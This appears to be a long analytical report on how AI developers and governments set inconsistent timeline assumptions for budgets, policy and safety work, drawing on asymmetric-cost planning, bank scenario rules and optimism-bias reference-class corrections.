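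AI developers hire outsiders to test particular models, and they obtain security certifications. But in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) see little evidence that anyone independent checks company-wide governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Any comparison therefore has to draw on published plans, executives' remarks and leaks. The table compares two companies and two governments using these sources. Anthropic's policy forecast comes from its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, and the other entries come from documents and statements described in earlier sections.

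| Organisation and purpose | Assumption or forecast | When stated | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, budget | Revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, short of full tenfold growth | February 2026 | Amodei's interview with Patel |
| Anthropic, policy | AI with the intellect of a Nobel laureate by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Published recommendations |
| Anthropic, risk work | Automated AI research as soon as early 2027 | 2026 | Post about its safety goals |
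| OpenAI, budget | Revenue of $36 billion in 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030 | 2026 | Leaked presentation |
| OpenAI, policy | Development may have to slow, if leading companies in several countries stop together | By July 2026 | Executives' statement, as described by the Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, risk work | An unreleased model may already be at the Critical level in cyber | August 2026 | Company announcement |
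| UK, budget | Productivity growth of 1.0% a year, including a small allowance for AI | November 2025 | Forecast by the independent budget office |
| UK, policy | Five possible worlds for 2030 | In use in 2026 | Government scenarios, as described by Mengesha and colleagues |
| UK, risk work | Leaves out emerging risks more than two years away | In use in 2026 | Study by Mengesha and colleagues |
| European Commission, budget | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | May 2025 | Speech by its president |
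| European Commission, policy | Training compute above 10^25 operations indicates a leading model | 2024 | Law |
| European Commission, risk work | Developers supply their own dated estimates | July 2025 | Code of Practice |

Anthropic is the clearest case of one organisation planning on several scenarios, and the only one whose chief executive has explained the difference between its plans at length. It sets safety goals in case AI research is automated within months, but buys compute on the assumption that customers will adopt AI more slowly than its own forecasts would allow.

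The other three are harder to judge. OpenAI's leaked projections give revenue without the capability forecast behind it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the finance and safety teams disagree. The UK's budget figure comes from an office that ministers do not control. The Commission told critics that the 2026 date was only one of several scenarios, so the date it plans on is unknown.

### The AI Safety Index

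If companies believe their own forecasts of AGI, they should be preparing for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies for its July 2026 index. Of the six categories, the companies did worst in "existential safety", which is roughly their readiness to keep much more capable AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

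The summer 2025 edition, reposted on a Chinese site as the Future of Life Institute's *AI安全指数*, contrasted companies' claims that they would achieve AGI within the decade with their grades for existential safety planning, none of which was above a D. One reviewer wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". The Independent reported that D was still the highest grade in the winter edition. The best grade has therefore risen by a third of a letter in a year, and the period for which Anthropic predicted Nobel-level AI has begun.

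A low grade does not prove that managers expect AGI later than they say. The category combines four indicators: a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and controls, its technical safety research and its support for research elsewhere. Some reviewers marked companies down because they doubted the methods would work. They objected, for example, that much of the research helps detect a dangerous model but does not prevent it from acting. A company could plan for AGI in 2027, work hard to make it safe and still get a D because nobody knows how to do that well.

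Whether Google DeepMind has a plan depends on what counts as one. In the company's technical safety agenda, Shah and colleagues treat powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and choose research to suit, so the company does have a planning assumption for its research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), an evidence sheet for the reviewers, lists that agenda and the September 2025 update of the company's safety framework. It also records that the institute found no explicit strategy explaining how the company would keep AGI aligned or under control.

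The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Reviewers relied largely on public material, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A good confidential plan would not have raised those four companies' grades. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One indicator, in a different category, is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

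Even so, the index is the best available evidence of a mismatch between what AI companies predict and what they have prepared for. It covers most of the leading developers and applies the same criteria to all of them, and even the highest-scoring companies fall far short. It can't show why the mismatch exists, and there are at least six possible reasons, some of them reasonable.

### Why the assumptions differ

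Departments often forecast different events under the same name. In the spring of 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but that people had misunderstood him to mean that 90% of software engineers would no longer be needed. He now describes separate milestones: AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks, then all of today's tasks. The last milestone is a large fall in demand for engineers. A manager budgeting for AI tools needs to know when AI will start writing most of the code, while a manager planning recruitment needs to know when demand for engineers will fall.

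Sarma and colleagues think governments should tie different policies to different events. Governments should base security measures on what a model can do, even before its release, but can base help for workers on observed job losses and falling wages. They should continue to support research whatever the forecast. A government that followed this advice would look inconsistent to anyone who compared only the dates in its plans.

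Plans also cover different lengths of time. An annual budget based on Amodei's forecast could reasonably leave out the "country of geniuses", which he expects within a few years, but a ten-year infrastructure plan could not. The EU has to fix the outline of its spending for seven years, a period far more likely to include the arrival of such AI than the UK's two-year window for emerging risks.

Plans based on old forecasts stay in use after new ones appear. Anthropic orders compute a year or more before using it, so its data centres and its newest safety goals reflect forecasts of different ages. Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their timelines in April, August and November 2026. A department that adopted the April dates and another that adopted the November ones would now be planning on different timelines, even if both fully trusted the same forecasters. Writing the forecast's date on each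 plan would reveal this and take almost no effort.

People in one organisation also trust different sources. A finance team sees customers' spending, a safety team reads METR's evaluations, and an economist may give more weight to the history of electricity. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, according to Sarma and colleagues. This disagreement becomes a problem when each team builds its own view into a plan without saying so.

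A difference in audience is a worse reason to use different forecasts, because the audience has no effect on when a capability will arrive. An organisation may reasonably explain the same forecast differently to different people. Optimistic forecasts attract money and staff, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and can persuade a government to act. Companies have reason to be more cautious in a share prospectus, because investors can sue over promises that fail. Von der Leyen used a bold forecast to argue for a flexible budget, and her spokesperson retreated from it when scientists objected. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

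Even when everyone agrees on the event, the horizon and the forecast, the consequences of being wrong can justify very different dates.

### How one forecast supports several dates

Suppose a planner must be ready for some capability by a date *r*, and the capability arrives at an uncertain date *T*. Each year of being ready too early costs *a*, for example in idle equipment. Each year of being ready too late costs *b*. The expected cost is

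$$C(r) = a\,E[\max(T - r,\,0)] + b\,E[\max(r - T,\,0)]$$

To find the cheapest date, consider putting off readiness by one more year. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date *r*. If it has not arrived, the planner saves *a*, and this happens with probability 1 − *F*(*r*). If it has arrived, the planner loses another *b*, with probability *F*(*r*). Waiting pays until the two balance:

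$$b\,F(r) = a\,(1 - F(r)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(r) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This probability is the planning percentile. Operations researchers use the same rule to calculate how many newspapers a vendor should stock when an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.

In this invented example, a forecast gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2042. Three departments in one organisation fully accept the forecast. The last column of the table shows what each department would expect to gain or lose by postponing the date it is due to be ready from 2033 to 2034.

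| Department | Cost of error | Planning percentile | Ready by | Waiting a year beyond 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Late is nine times as bad (*b* = 9*a*) | 10% | 2028 | Loses 4*a* |
| Budget office | Equal (*a* = *b*) | 50% | 2033 | Makes no difference |
| Compute buyer | Early is four times as bad (*a* = 4*b*) | 80% | 2042 | Saves 1.5*b* |

The plans use dates 14 years apart, though nobody has made a mistake or misled anyone. If the safety team adopted the compute buyer's date for consistency, it would have an 80% chance of being late.

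These are the dates by which each department must be ready, so each has to subtract the time it needs to prepare. If both need two years, a compute buyer would order its data centre in 2040, and a safety team would have to start building its defences in 2026, when the chance of the capability arriving that year may look tiny.

The rule also works backwards. Given a plan and a forecast, anyone can calculate how costly the planner must think it is to be late:

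$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{1 - F(r)}{F(r)}$$

In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues gave probabilities of between 35% and 65% that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. A safety team that accepts this range and plans to be ready at the end of 2027 is treating being a year late as somewhere between half and 1.9 times as bad as being a year early. Few safety teams would defend those ratios. A team that thought being late was nine times as bad would need to be ready by the date when the chance that such AI had already arrived reached 10%, which on this forecast is well before the end of 2027.

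The same calculation shows the problem with applying the UK's two-year limit to median forecasts. An official who lists a risk only when its median date is within two years waits until *F* reaches 50% at that horizon. That is right only if preparing a year late for an AI emergency does no more harm than preparing a year early.

The answer is only as accurate as the estimates of *a* and *b*, and planners tend to notice one kind of harm more than the other. Sarma and colleagues point out that failing to prepare for a dangerous capability would be obvious, whereas the harms of premature precaution are diffuse. Compliance costs can favour large companies over start-ups, rules can hamper defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Suppose the safety team finds that it overlooked such harms and that *a* should be three times its first estimate. Being late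 is then three times as bad as being early, the planning percentile rises to 25%, and the date moves from 2028 to about 2030 (assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2028 and 2033).

### Bankruptcy and catastrophe

The rule assumes that every year of error does the same harm and that the planner survives the error. Neither assumption holds for a company that might go bankrupt. Amodei feared this would happen to Anthropic if it bought compute for growth that arrived a year late.

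Suppose the compute buyer has enough cash for three years of idle machines. It would then fail if it were ready in 2042 and demand arrived after 2045. The average cost of waiting is therefore little use as a guide, and the buyer needs to limit its chance of ruin instead. If it will accept a 5% chance, and the invented forecast reaches 95% in 2055, it should be ready no earlier than 2052, ten years later than under the percentile rule.

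Some AGI forecasts never reach the 95% probability that a company would need if it accepted only a 5% chance of ruin. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, for instance, gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. A company relying on this forecast could not plan, for any date this century, to buy compute that would pay for itself only if AGI arrived. It would have to buy machines that other customers could use, or sign contracts it could leave.

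When being late would be catastrophic, the plan depends on the far tail of the distribution. If being a year late is 99 times as bad as being a year early, the planning percentile is 1%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%. Forecasters have the least evidence about this tail, and small changes in method can move the date by years. Sarma and colleagues also warn that someone who takes the asymmetry to extremes can use it to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

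An organisation can instead decide how much risk of being unprepared it will accept, and spend enough to stay under that limit. It then doesn't have to put a monetary value on a catastrophe, but someone still has to choose the limit and estimate whether the plan meets it.

A developer can also make being late less harmful. If its safeguards are not ready, it can hold the model back and lose sales rather than risk a disaster. This lowers *b*, so the developer can reasonably plan for a later date, but only if it would actually hold the model back. The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached certain red lines. The rule implies that a company that withdraws such a pledge should bring its safety deadlines forward. Anthropic did add dated safety goals when it rewrote its policy. Its November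 pause shows that a company may stop without having promised to, but other organisations cannot plan on such a pause.

### Plans that no single forecast could justify

Costs can explain why departments prepare for different dates. They cannot explain why departments give different probabilities for the same event. Imagine a developer that tells investors there is an even chance that AI will be doing most office work for paying customers by 2029. In the same month it tells a regulator that there is only a 10% chance of AI being able to do most office work by then. Customers cannot pay for a capability that does not exist, so

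$$P(\text{revenue by 2029}) \le P(\text{capability by 2029})$$

Either at least one of the statements is wrong, or the company has two forecasts and chooses between them depending on the audience. A delay between capability and revenue makes the contradiction worse, because the capability would have to arrive well before 2029.

A developer could coherently give the capability a 50% chance by 2029 and the revenue a 10% chance, as long as it expected adoption to be slow. Anthropic's plans also treat the capability as more likely than the revenue.

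Some combinations are possible but hard to defend. Suppose the company keeps the invented forecast but reverses the dates, buying compute to be ready in 2028 and finishing its safeguards in 2042. It could still say that both plans came from one forecast, but it would have to claim that running short of chips is nine times as bad as having them idle, and that safeguards against a dangerous model do four times as much harm a year early as a year late. Almost any date can be justified by some assumption about how bad it is to be early or late, so the company has to state those assumptions along with its dates before anyone can judge whether the plan is reasonable.

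Governments face a milder version of this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that strict near-term safety requirements make sense if timelines are short, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce assumes that they are longer. A government can adopt both if it expects AI capabilities to advance quickly but be adopted slowly. It should state that expectation, because the combination fails if companies replace workers as soon as the technology allows. A government that intends to respond to job losses also has to set up retraining programmes and more generous unemployment insurance before any losses appear, because both take years of legislative and administrative work.

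### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

A court has examined a company's use of two assumptions about the same uncertain future. In October 2018, New York's attorney general sued the oil company ExxonMobil, alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate policy. The company had published a "proxy cost" of carbon that rose to as much as $60 a ton in 2030 in richer countries. The state alleged that, until 2014, ExxonMobil's internal guidance for evaluating projects had used only $40 for the same year. A lower figure makes a project that emits a lot of carbon look more profitable.

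ExxonMobil replied that the numbers measured different things. It used the proxy cost to estimate how climate policies of every kind, including efficiency standards, would reduce worldwide demand for oil and gas. The other figure was the price a particular project might pay for its own emissions. A refinery can face a low carbon price even while policy sharply cuts demand for its products, so a company could use both figures without contradiction.

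Justice Barry Ostrager of the New York Supreme Court ruled for ExxonMobil in December 2019, after a trial without a jury. The state had dropped two fraud claims at the end of the trial. Its main claim relied on the Martin Act, a state securities law that did not require it to prove that ExxonMobil intended to deceive anyone. But Ostrager accepted that the two costs had different purposes, and found that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled. He also thought that no reasonable investor at the time would have based a decision on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away for unidentified projects.

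The ruling supports the idea that two planning assumptions can be legitimate when they refer to different things. But Ostrager was deciding whether investors had been deceived, so he did not have to decide whether $40 was a sensible figure for evaluating a project, and a company can win such a case even if its planning assumption is poor.

His point about distant costs would also help an AI developer much less. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and its boldest forecasts concern the next year or two. An investor could reasonably care whether the company's revenue plan depends on a capability that its safety team does not expect in time. The company could still argue that capability and revenue are different targets, and its argument would be stronger if it had written down the difference beforehand.

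### What supervisors ask of banks

Banks have to use several economic scenarios, and their supervisors ask them to show how the scenarios fit together. A bank usually bases its budget on the path it expects the economy to take. For loan losses, the international accounting standard IFRS 9, in force since 2018, requires an unbiased estimate that weights a range of outcomes by their probability. To plan its capital, a bank also has to check whether it would survive a severe recession it does not expect.

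An invented bank might start with these scenarios:

| Economy | Probability | Losses on loans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 60% | £100 million |
| Downturn | 30% | £220 million |
| Severe recession | 10% | £700 million |

The budget team would start from £100 million. The accountants would weight all three outcomes and get £196 million, and the team responsible for capital would test the bank against £700 million. The teams are using one set of scenarios for three purposes, and the bank can fully explain the differences between their figures. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly think that the teams disagreed about the economy.

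A bank could not explain why it used 6% unemployment in its budget and 4% in its accounts for the same expected path and the same quarter. Managers have reasons to let the two differ, because an optimistic forecast in the accounts reduces the provision for bad loans and so raises reported profit, while a pessimistic forecast in the budget leads to sales targets that are easier to beat.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, addressed the problem in its *Guidance on credit risk and accounting for expected credit losses* (2015). It expects the forward-looking information behind a bank's loan-loss estimates to be consistent with what the bank uses elsewhere in its accounts and in its budgets, strategic plans and capital plans. In its 2018 guide to banks' internal capital assessments, the European Central Bank similarly expects capital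 planning to fit the bank's business plans. A bank can still use different scenarios for different purposes, and it needs to, because a capital test that assumed the same economy as the budget would not show how the bank would cope in a worse one. But it has to be able to trace its scenarios to compatible assumptions and explain where they differ.

Banks have records of many recessions, official economic forecasts to compare with their own, and supervisors who can demand to see their calculations. AI developers lack these advantages and have no completed case of AGI from which to estimate losses or scenario weights. But even without good forecasts, a developer's finance and safety teams could each record which event they are planning for, the date of the forecast they used, the probability they took from it, and the losses they assumed from being early or late.

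An internal auditor who reports to the board would be well placed to compare those records. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. Gomez and colleagues do not discuss planning assumptions, but they rate audits of governance as cheaper than audits of models, less disruptive to releases and slower to go out of date. An audit of forecasts would probably lack the last advantage. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who checked once a year could approve a consistent set of assumptions and find, three generations of models later, that one department had changed its assumptions and the others had not.

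## Correcting forecasts with reference classes and optimism-bias adjustments

An auditor who keeps old forecasts can also check how accurate they were. If a department's projects have usually taken a third longer than it estimated, a planner can add a third to its next estimate. British officials have to adjust estimates of the cost and duration of public projects in roughly this way. AI planners have fewer finished cases to learn from, and their forecasts have sometimes underestimated the speed of progress and sometimes overestimated it.

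### The inside and outside views

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story to explain a forecasting method that he had already developed for the British government.

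The expert had made two forecasts from the same knowledge. Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this kind of mistake in 1979. People concentrate on what they know about the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called forecasting from the details of the case the "inside view" and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the "outside view".

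Kahneman's team could have learned more from the outside view than "about eight years". Only 60% of similar teams ever finished. If their finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, half of all the teams that started would have finished within about nine and a half years. No deadline would have given an 80% chance of success. A planner who looked only at completed projects would have missed this.

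Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to ignore what they knew about their own case. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a five-step version of their method, in which a forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average of similar cases. If *x* is the estimate, *m* the average and *r* the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, then

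$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + r\,(x - m)$$

Suppose similar projects took 24 months on average and a team guesses 12. If past guesses had no correlation with outcomes (*r* = 0), the team should expect 24 months. If *r* is 0.25, it should expect 21. The team should therefore keep a guess far from the average only if past guesses closely tracked outcomes.

### How to work out a correction

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure for large public works. He found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more. Rail lines also attracted only about half the expected passengers. Planners usually underestimated costs, and their forecasts did not improve over the 70 years he studied. If poor data had caused these errors, overestimates should have been about as common as underestimates, and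 the forecasts should have improved over time.

Flyvbjerg attributes low cost estimates to a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate distortion. Cities compete for national grants, so a planner who gives a realistic cost may lose the money to one who underestimates it. The reason for a low estimate affects how well any correction works. Forecasters who made honest mistakes will welcome a better method, while those who gain from a low estimate will resist it unless someone checks their figures and penalises bad ones.

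His procedure begins with a *reference class*, a set of completed past cases similar enough to the present one to show how forecasts of its kind turn out. The forecaster divides each actual result by the original forecast, puts the ratios in order and chooses the one that gives the certainty the planner wants:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = \text{original forecast} \times Q_p$$

Here *Q*ₚ is the ratio that a share *p* of past cases did not exceed. Suppose ten earlier projects had duration ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5. A team now forecasts that its project will take 12 months.

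| What the planner wants | Ratio | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of finishing in time | 1.25 | 15 months |
| The average duration | 1.37 | About 16 months |
| 80% certainty | 1.6 | About 19 months |
| 90% certainty | 1.9 | About 23 months |

The median ratio is 1.25. For 80% certainty, the planner uses 1.6, because eight of the ten projects had ratios of 1.6 or lower. This applies the planning percentile to past errors. The correction is an *optimism-bias adjustment*, and planners often call the percentage they add an "uplift".

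Flyvbjerg calculated real uplifts for the UK's Department for Transport in 2004. From 172 completed roads he got 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for 80% certainty, so a £100 million motorway needs a budget of £115 million or £132 million. For rail the uplifts are 40% and 57%, which turn a £300 million metro into £420 million or £471 million. (His text gives £504 million for the second figure, but that matches his uplift for 90% certainty.)

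Engineers first used the uplifts that October to check plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, giving about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the engineers estimated that the project would need £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They could conclude that the promoters' total was probably too low without finding a mistake in the calculations.

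### The UK Treasury's rule

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to adjust for optimism bias by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their own organisation's past errors, or on those of similar public bodies.

Departments without such records can use a table in *Optimism Bias*, guidance from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry. The guidance suggests adding up to 24% to the cost of a standard building and up to 66% for unusual civil engineering. For equipment and development, which includes software and "leading edge projects", the top figures are 200% on cost and 54% on duration. With the full 54% added, a 12-month software project would be planned to take about 18 and a half months. These percentages are averages of past overruns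 at an early planning stage, so some projects did worse.

Officials can reduce the uplift as they deal with particular risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a hypothetical £100 million project with an initial uplift of 66%, for a total of £166 million. Its planners then spend £10 million to remove a risk that would have cost £30 million. This raises the basic cost to £110 million and lowers the uplift to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. The Treasury advises against giving the £36 million to the project in advance. Flyvbjerg had warned that builders tend to spend a reserve because it is available.

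This second step lets planners argue their way back to the original figure. According to an undated London School of Economics blog post, this happened with the high-speed railway HS2, where government officials began with the highest suggested uplift, then reduced it repeatedly because they had plans to limit the risks. But the uplift exists because plans, including those for limiting risk, tend to be optimistic. In its guidance, HM Treasury asks for tangible, independently verified evidence before any reduction. A safety team should be equally strict if someone proposes to shorten its schedule because AI tools will soon make the work faster.

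The Treasury's table is also old, based on a 2002 study by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. It has no uplift for benefits because the firm could not find enough data. The missing uplift would matter to an AI developer, whose revenue is often harder to forecast than its building costs.

### Whether the adjustments improve accuracy

The Department for Transport commissioned new evidence from Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that now holds Flyvbjerg's database. The resulting report, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), cites several studies in which reference classes beat conventional methods. One covered 420 building projects in Turkey and found that the advantage was largest at early stages. Two others covered British offshore wind farms, but only nine in one study and ten in the other. The consultancy concludes that the method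 outperforms others only when the past projects are similar, the new project is large and the class contains enough cases, and it considers 20 to 30 enough.

The department's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* has more direct evidence. After planners had added the uplifts and reserves then in use, rail costs rose by only 7% on average across the planning stages. This compares well with Flyvbjerg's 45%, although the two figures come from different projects and methods. The average is also a poor guide to individual projects, because large errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

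In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), outside reviewers De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues broadly approved of the consultancy's work. They agreed that reference classes were the best choice for early estimates, though detailed models of a project's separate tasks might do better later. Because the data were confidential, the reviewers could not repeat the analysis. They asked for the method's predictions to be compared with actual costs since 2004 and for the method to be tested on projects left out of the original calculation. Without these tests, the case for the uplifts rests on a few small studies and the sensible idea that past errors tend to recur.

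De Reyck and colleagues also suggested dropping cases at random to see how much the answer changed. With the ten invented projects, leaving out the fastest one raises the corrected forecast from 19 months to 23, because eight of the remaining nine then have to fall within the limit to give at least 80% certainty.

They also objected to using the median in economic analysis. Suppose the ten ratios describe costs, and an organisation runs ten similar projects that it expects to cost £10 million each. It would set aside £125 million if it used the median, but the projects would cost £137 million if they repeated the past pattern. The few very expensive projects raise the average much more than the median, so an organisation that pays for all of its projects needs to use the average.

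The choice of class can matter even more than the choice of statistic. Here is the same 12-month forecast, corrected with delays to real IT projects in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*:

| Reference class | Number of projects | Even chance | 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects worldwide | 1,318 | 12 months | 19 months |
| UK IT projects | 36 | 18 months | 29 months |

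A British planner could defend either row, because the worldwide class is much larger but the UK projects may be more similar to the planner's own. At 80% certainty, the choice changes the forecast date by ten months, and someone who dislikes the later date can always argue for the other class. An organisation can limit this temptation by choosing the class before anyone calculates the result.

### AI forecasts that have come due

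A developer can use this method most easily on projects it controls, such as building safeguards or training staff, because it knows when each one began, how long it was scheduled to take and when it ended. Anthropic allowed about ten months for the red-teaming goal it set in February 2026 and finished in about seven and a half, so the ratio of actual to planned time was roughly 0.7. One early finish doesn't justify shortening the next schedule, but 20 or 30 such records would make a usable reference class.

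Electricity companies have better data on AI's physical growth. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, receives requests from many more data centres than it expects to supply at full power. Its 2025 long-term forecast counted new data centres at about half the power they had requested, because earlier ones had used about half of what they requested. It also assumed they would connect around six months late.

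This optimism-bias adjustment is based on measured results, but it could leave the grid too small if AI data centres run closer to full power than the older ones in the sample. A company that knows about the discount can also ask for twice as much power as it needs. Governments have the same problem with promoters of building projects. A promoter who expects officials to add 40% to an estimate can cancel the correction by cutting the estimate by 29%.

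The record on AI capabilities is shorter and more mixed.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming: 14% | 33% | Too slow |
| An expert panel's forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026 | Models had nearly reached it in May | Too slow |
| Anthropic's revenue plan for 2026 | Actual revenue was much higher | Too slow |
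| *AI 2027*, progress through 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, progress up to August 2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measure | Too fast |

The size of the time-horizon error depends on how much horizons grow in the rest of the year. If they kept doubling every four months, they would grow 3.4 times in the roughly seven months from May to the deadline, and the panel would have underestimated the final figure by about that factor.

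Executives have also been too optimistic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in July 2026 that AI agents had developed more slowly than he expected. But a planner cannot calculate a ratio from such a remark without an earlier forecast that gave a date and a definite result.

The errors differ partly because of who made the forecasts. *AI 2027* was written by people who expected unusually fast progress, while the benchmark forecasts came from panels with a wider range of views. A single correction for all AI forecasts would average these errors and could make both kinds of forecast worse.

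A scenario can be right about some subjects and wrong about others. *AI 2027* described the automation of coding in early 2026, and then China bringing its AI projects together and making computing power a priority. By August 2026, its authors thought the description of coding had been very accurate, but they saw little sign of the changes in China. Someone planning software work could therefore trust the scenario more than someone planning export controls.

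#### Turning an error into a correction

The way to correct a forecast also depends on what kind of forecast it is. The programming score was 2.4 times the experts' forecast, but a planner cannot multiply every score by 2.4, because a forecast of 50% would become 120%. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the result below 100%. The forecast of 14% means odds of 0.16 to 1 that the system solves a given problem, and the actual score of 33% means 0.49 to 1, three times as high. Tripling the odds turns a forecast of 50% into 75%, and one of 80% into 92%.

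To adjust a scenario's dates, a planner can divide the forecast time by the ratio of observed to predicted pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, events forecast to take 12 months take about 18.5. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used in August, they take 16. He applied this adjustment to the scenario's date for an Automated Coder and got mid-2027, or early 2028 if the true pace was nearer 60%. His other methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident.

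The agreement is encouraging, but his correction comes from a single scenario, graded by the people who wrote it. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall in the measured pace comes from that revision.

A large set of resolved benchmark questions would not necessarily be much better. If AI improves unexpectedly fast in one year, experts will underestimate most of that year's scores together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases the sample is worth. If *n* is the number of forecasts and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors, then

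$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. Forecasters would need results from many years to get the 20 or 30 cases that Oxford Global Projects recommends, and the oldest results would come from a period when AI progressed quite differently.

#### Which way to adjust

The word "optimism" can mislead a safety team, because the safer direction to adjust a forecast depends on what the team is forecasting. The Treasury's rule lengthens estimates of how long projects will take. That is prudent when estimating when a safeguard will be ready, but if the team applied the rule to a dangerous capability, it would expect the danger later and prepare more slowly.

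Suppose a team expects to finish a safeguard in 12 months and expects the dangerous capability in 18, which seems to leave six months to spare. Based on the ten invented projects, the team can be 80% certain of finishing the safeguard only within about 19 months. If similar capabilities have tended to arrive in 80% of the forecast time, this one would arrive after about 14 months. The safeguard would then come nearly five months after the capability, so the team would need to start earlier, simplify the work or find another defence in the meantime.

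### Reference classes for human-level AI

Forecasters cannot check dates for human-level AI in the same way, because it has not arrived. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala instead examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

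Forecasters' tendency to say "in about 20 years" in every decade suggests that they knew little about the date, but it does not show how to correct today's forecasts. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. After 61 years, the ratio of the actual wait to his predicted wait is at least 3, and it will keep rising until such machines exist. Multiplying current forecasts by 3 would treat this minimum as the final ratio.

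A deeper problem is that the sample can contain only failures until human-level AI exists. Every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and predictions for 2040 cannot be counted yet, even if they turn out to be exactly right. The record would look the same if the technology were going to arrive next year. It is a fair reason not to trust a confident expert, but it contains almost no information about how much longer the technology will take.

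#### Davidson's approach

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to get around this by asking how often people achieve ambitious goals of a similar kind. He treated each year of AI research as an attempt that might produce AGI. His method starts with the chance of success in the first year, *p*, and lowers the annual chance as failures accumulate. After *n* years without success, the probability of success within the next *m* years is

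$$P = \frac{m}{1/p + n + m - 1}$$

Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is the probability someone starts with before looking at more detailed evidence. This one uses only a little information about AI, such as when serious research began. To choose *p*, he looked at several reference classes, including technologies that transformed work and famous mathematical problems. He thought values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 were reasonable and used about 1 in 300 as his central figure.

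If AI research began in 1956, the formula gives these probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036:

| Chance in the first year | Calculated at the end of 2020 | Calculated at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |

Davidson also counted attempts by research or computation instead of by year. Both have grown quickly, so this method counts more attempts in the coming years and gives a higher probability. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

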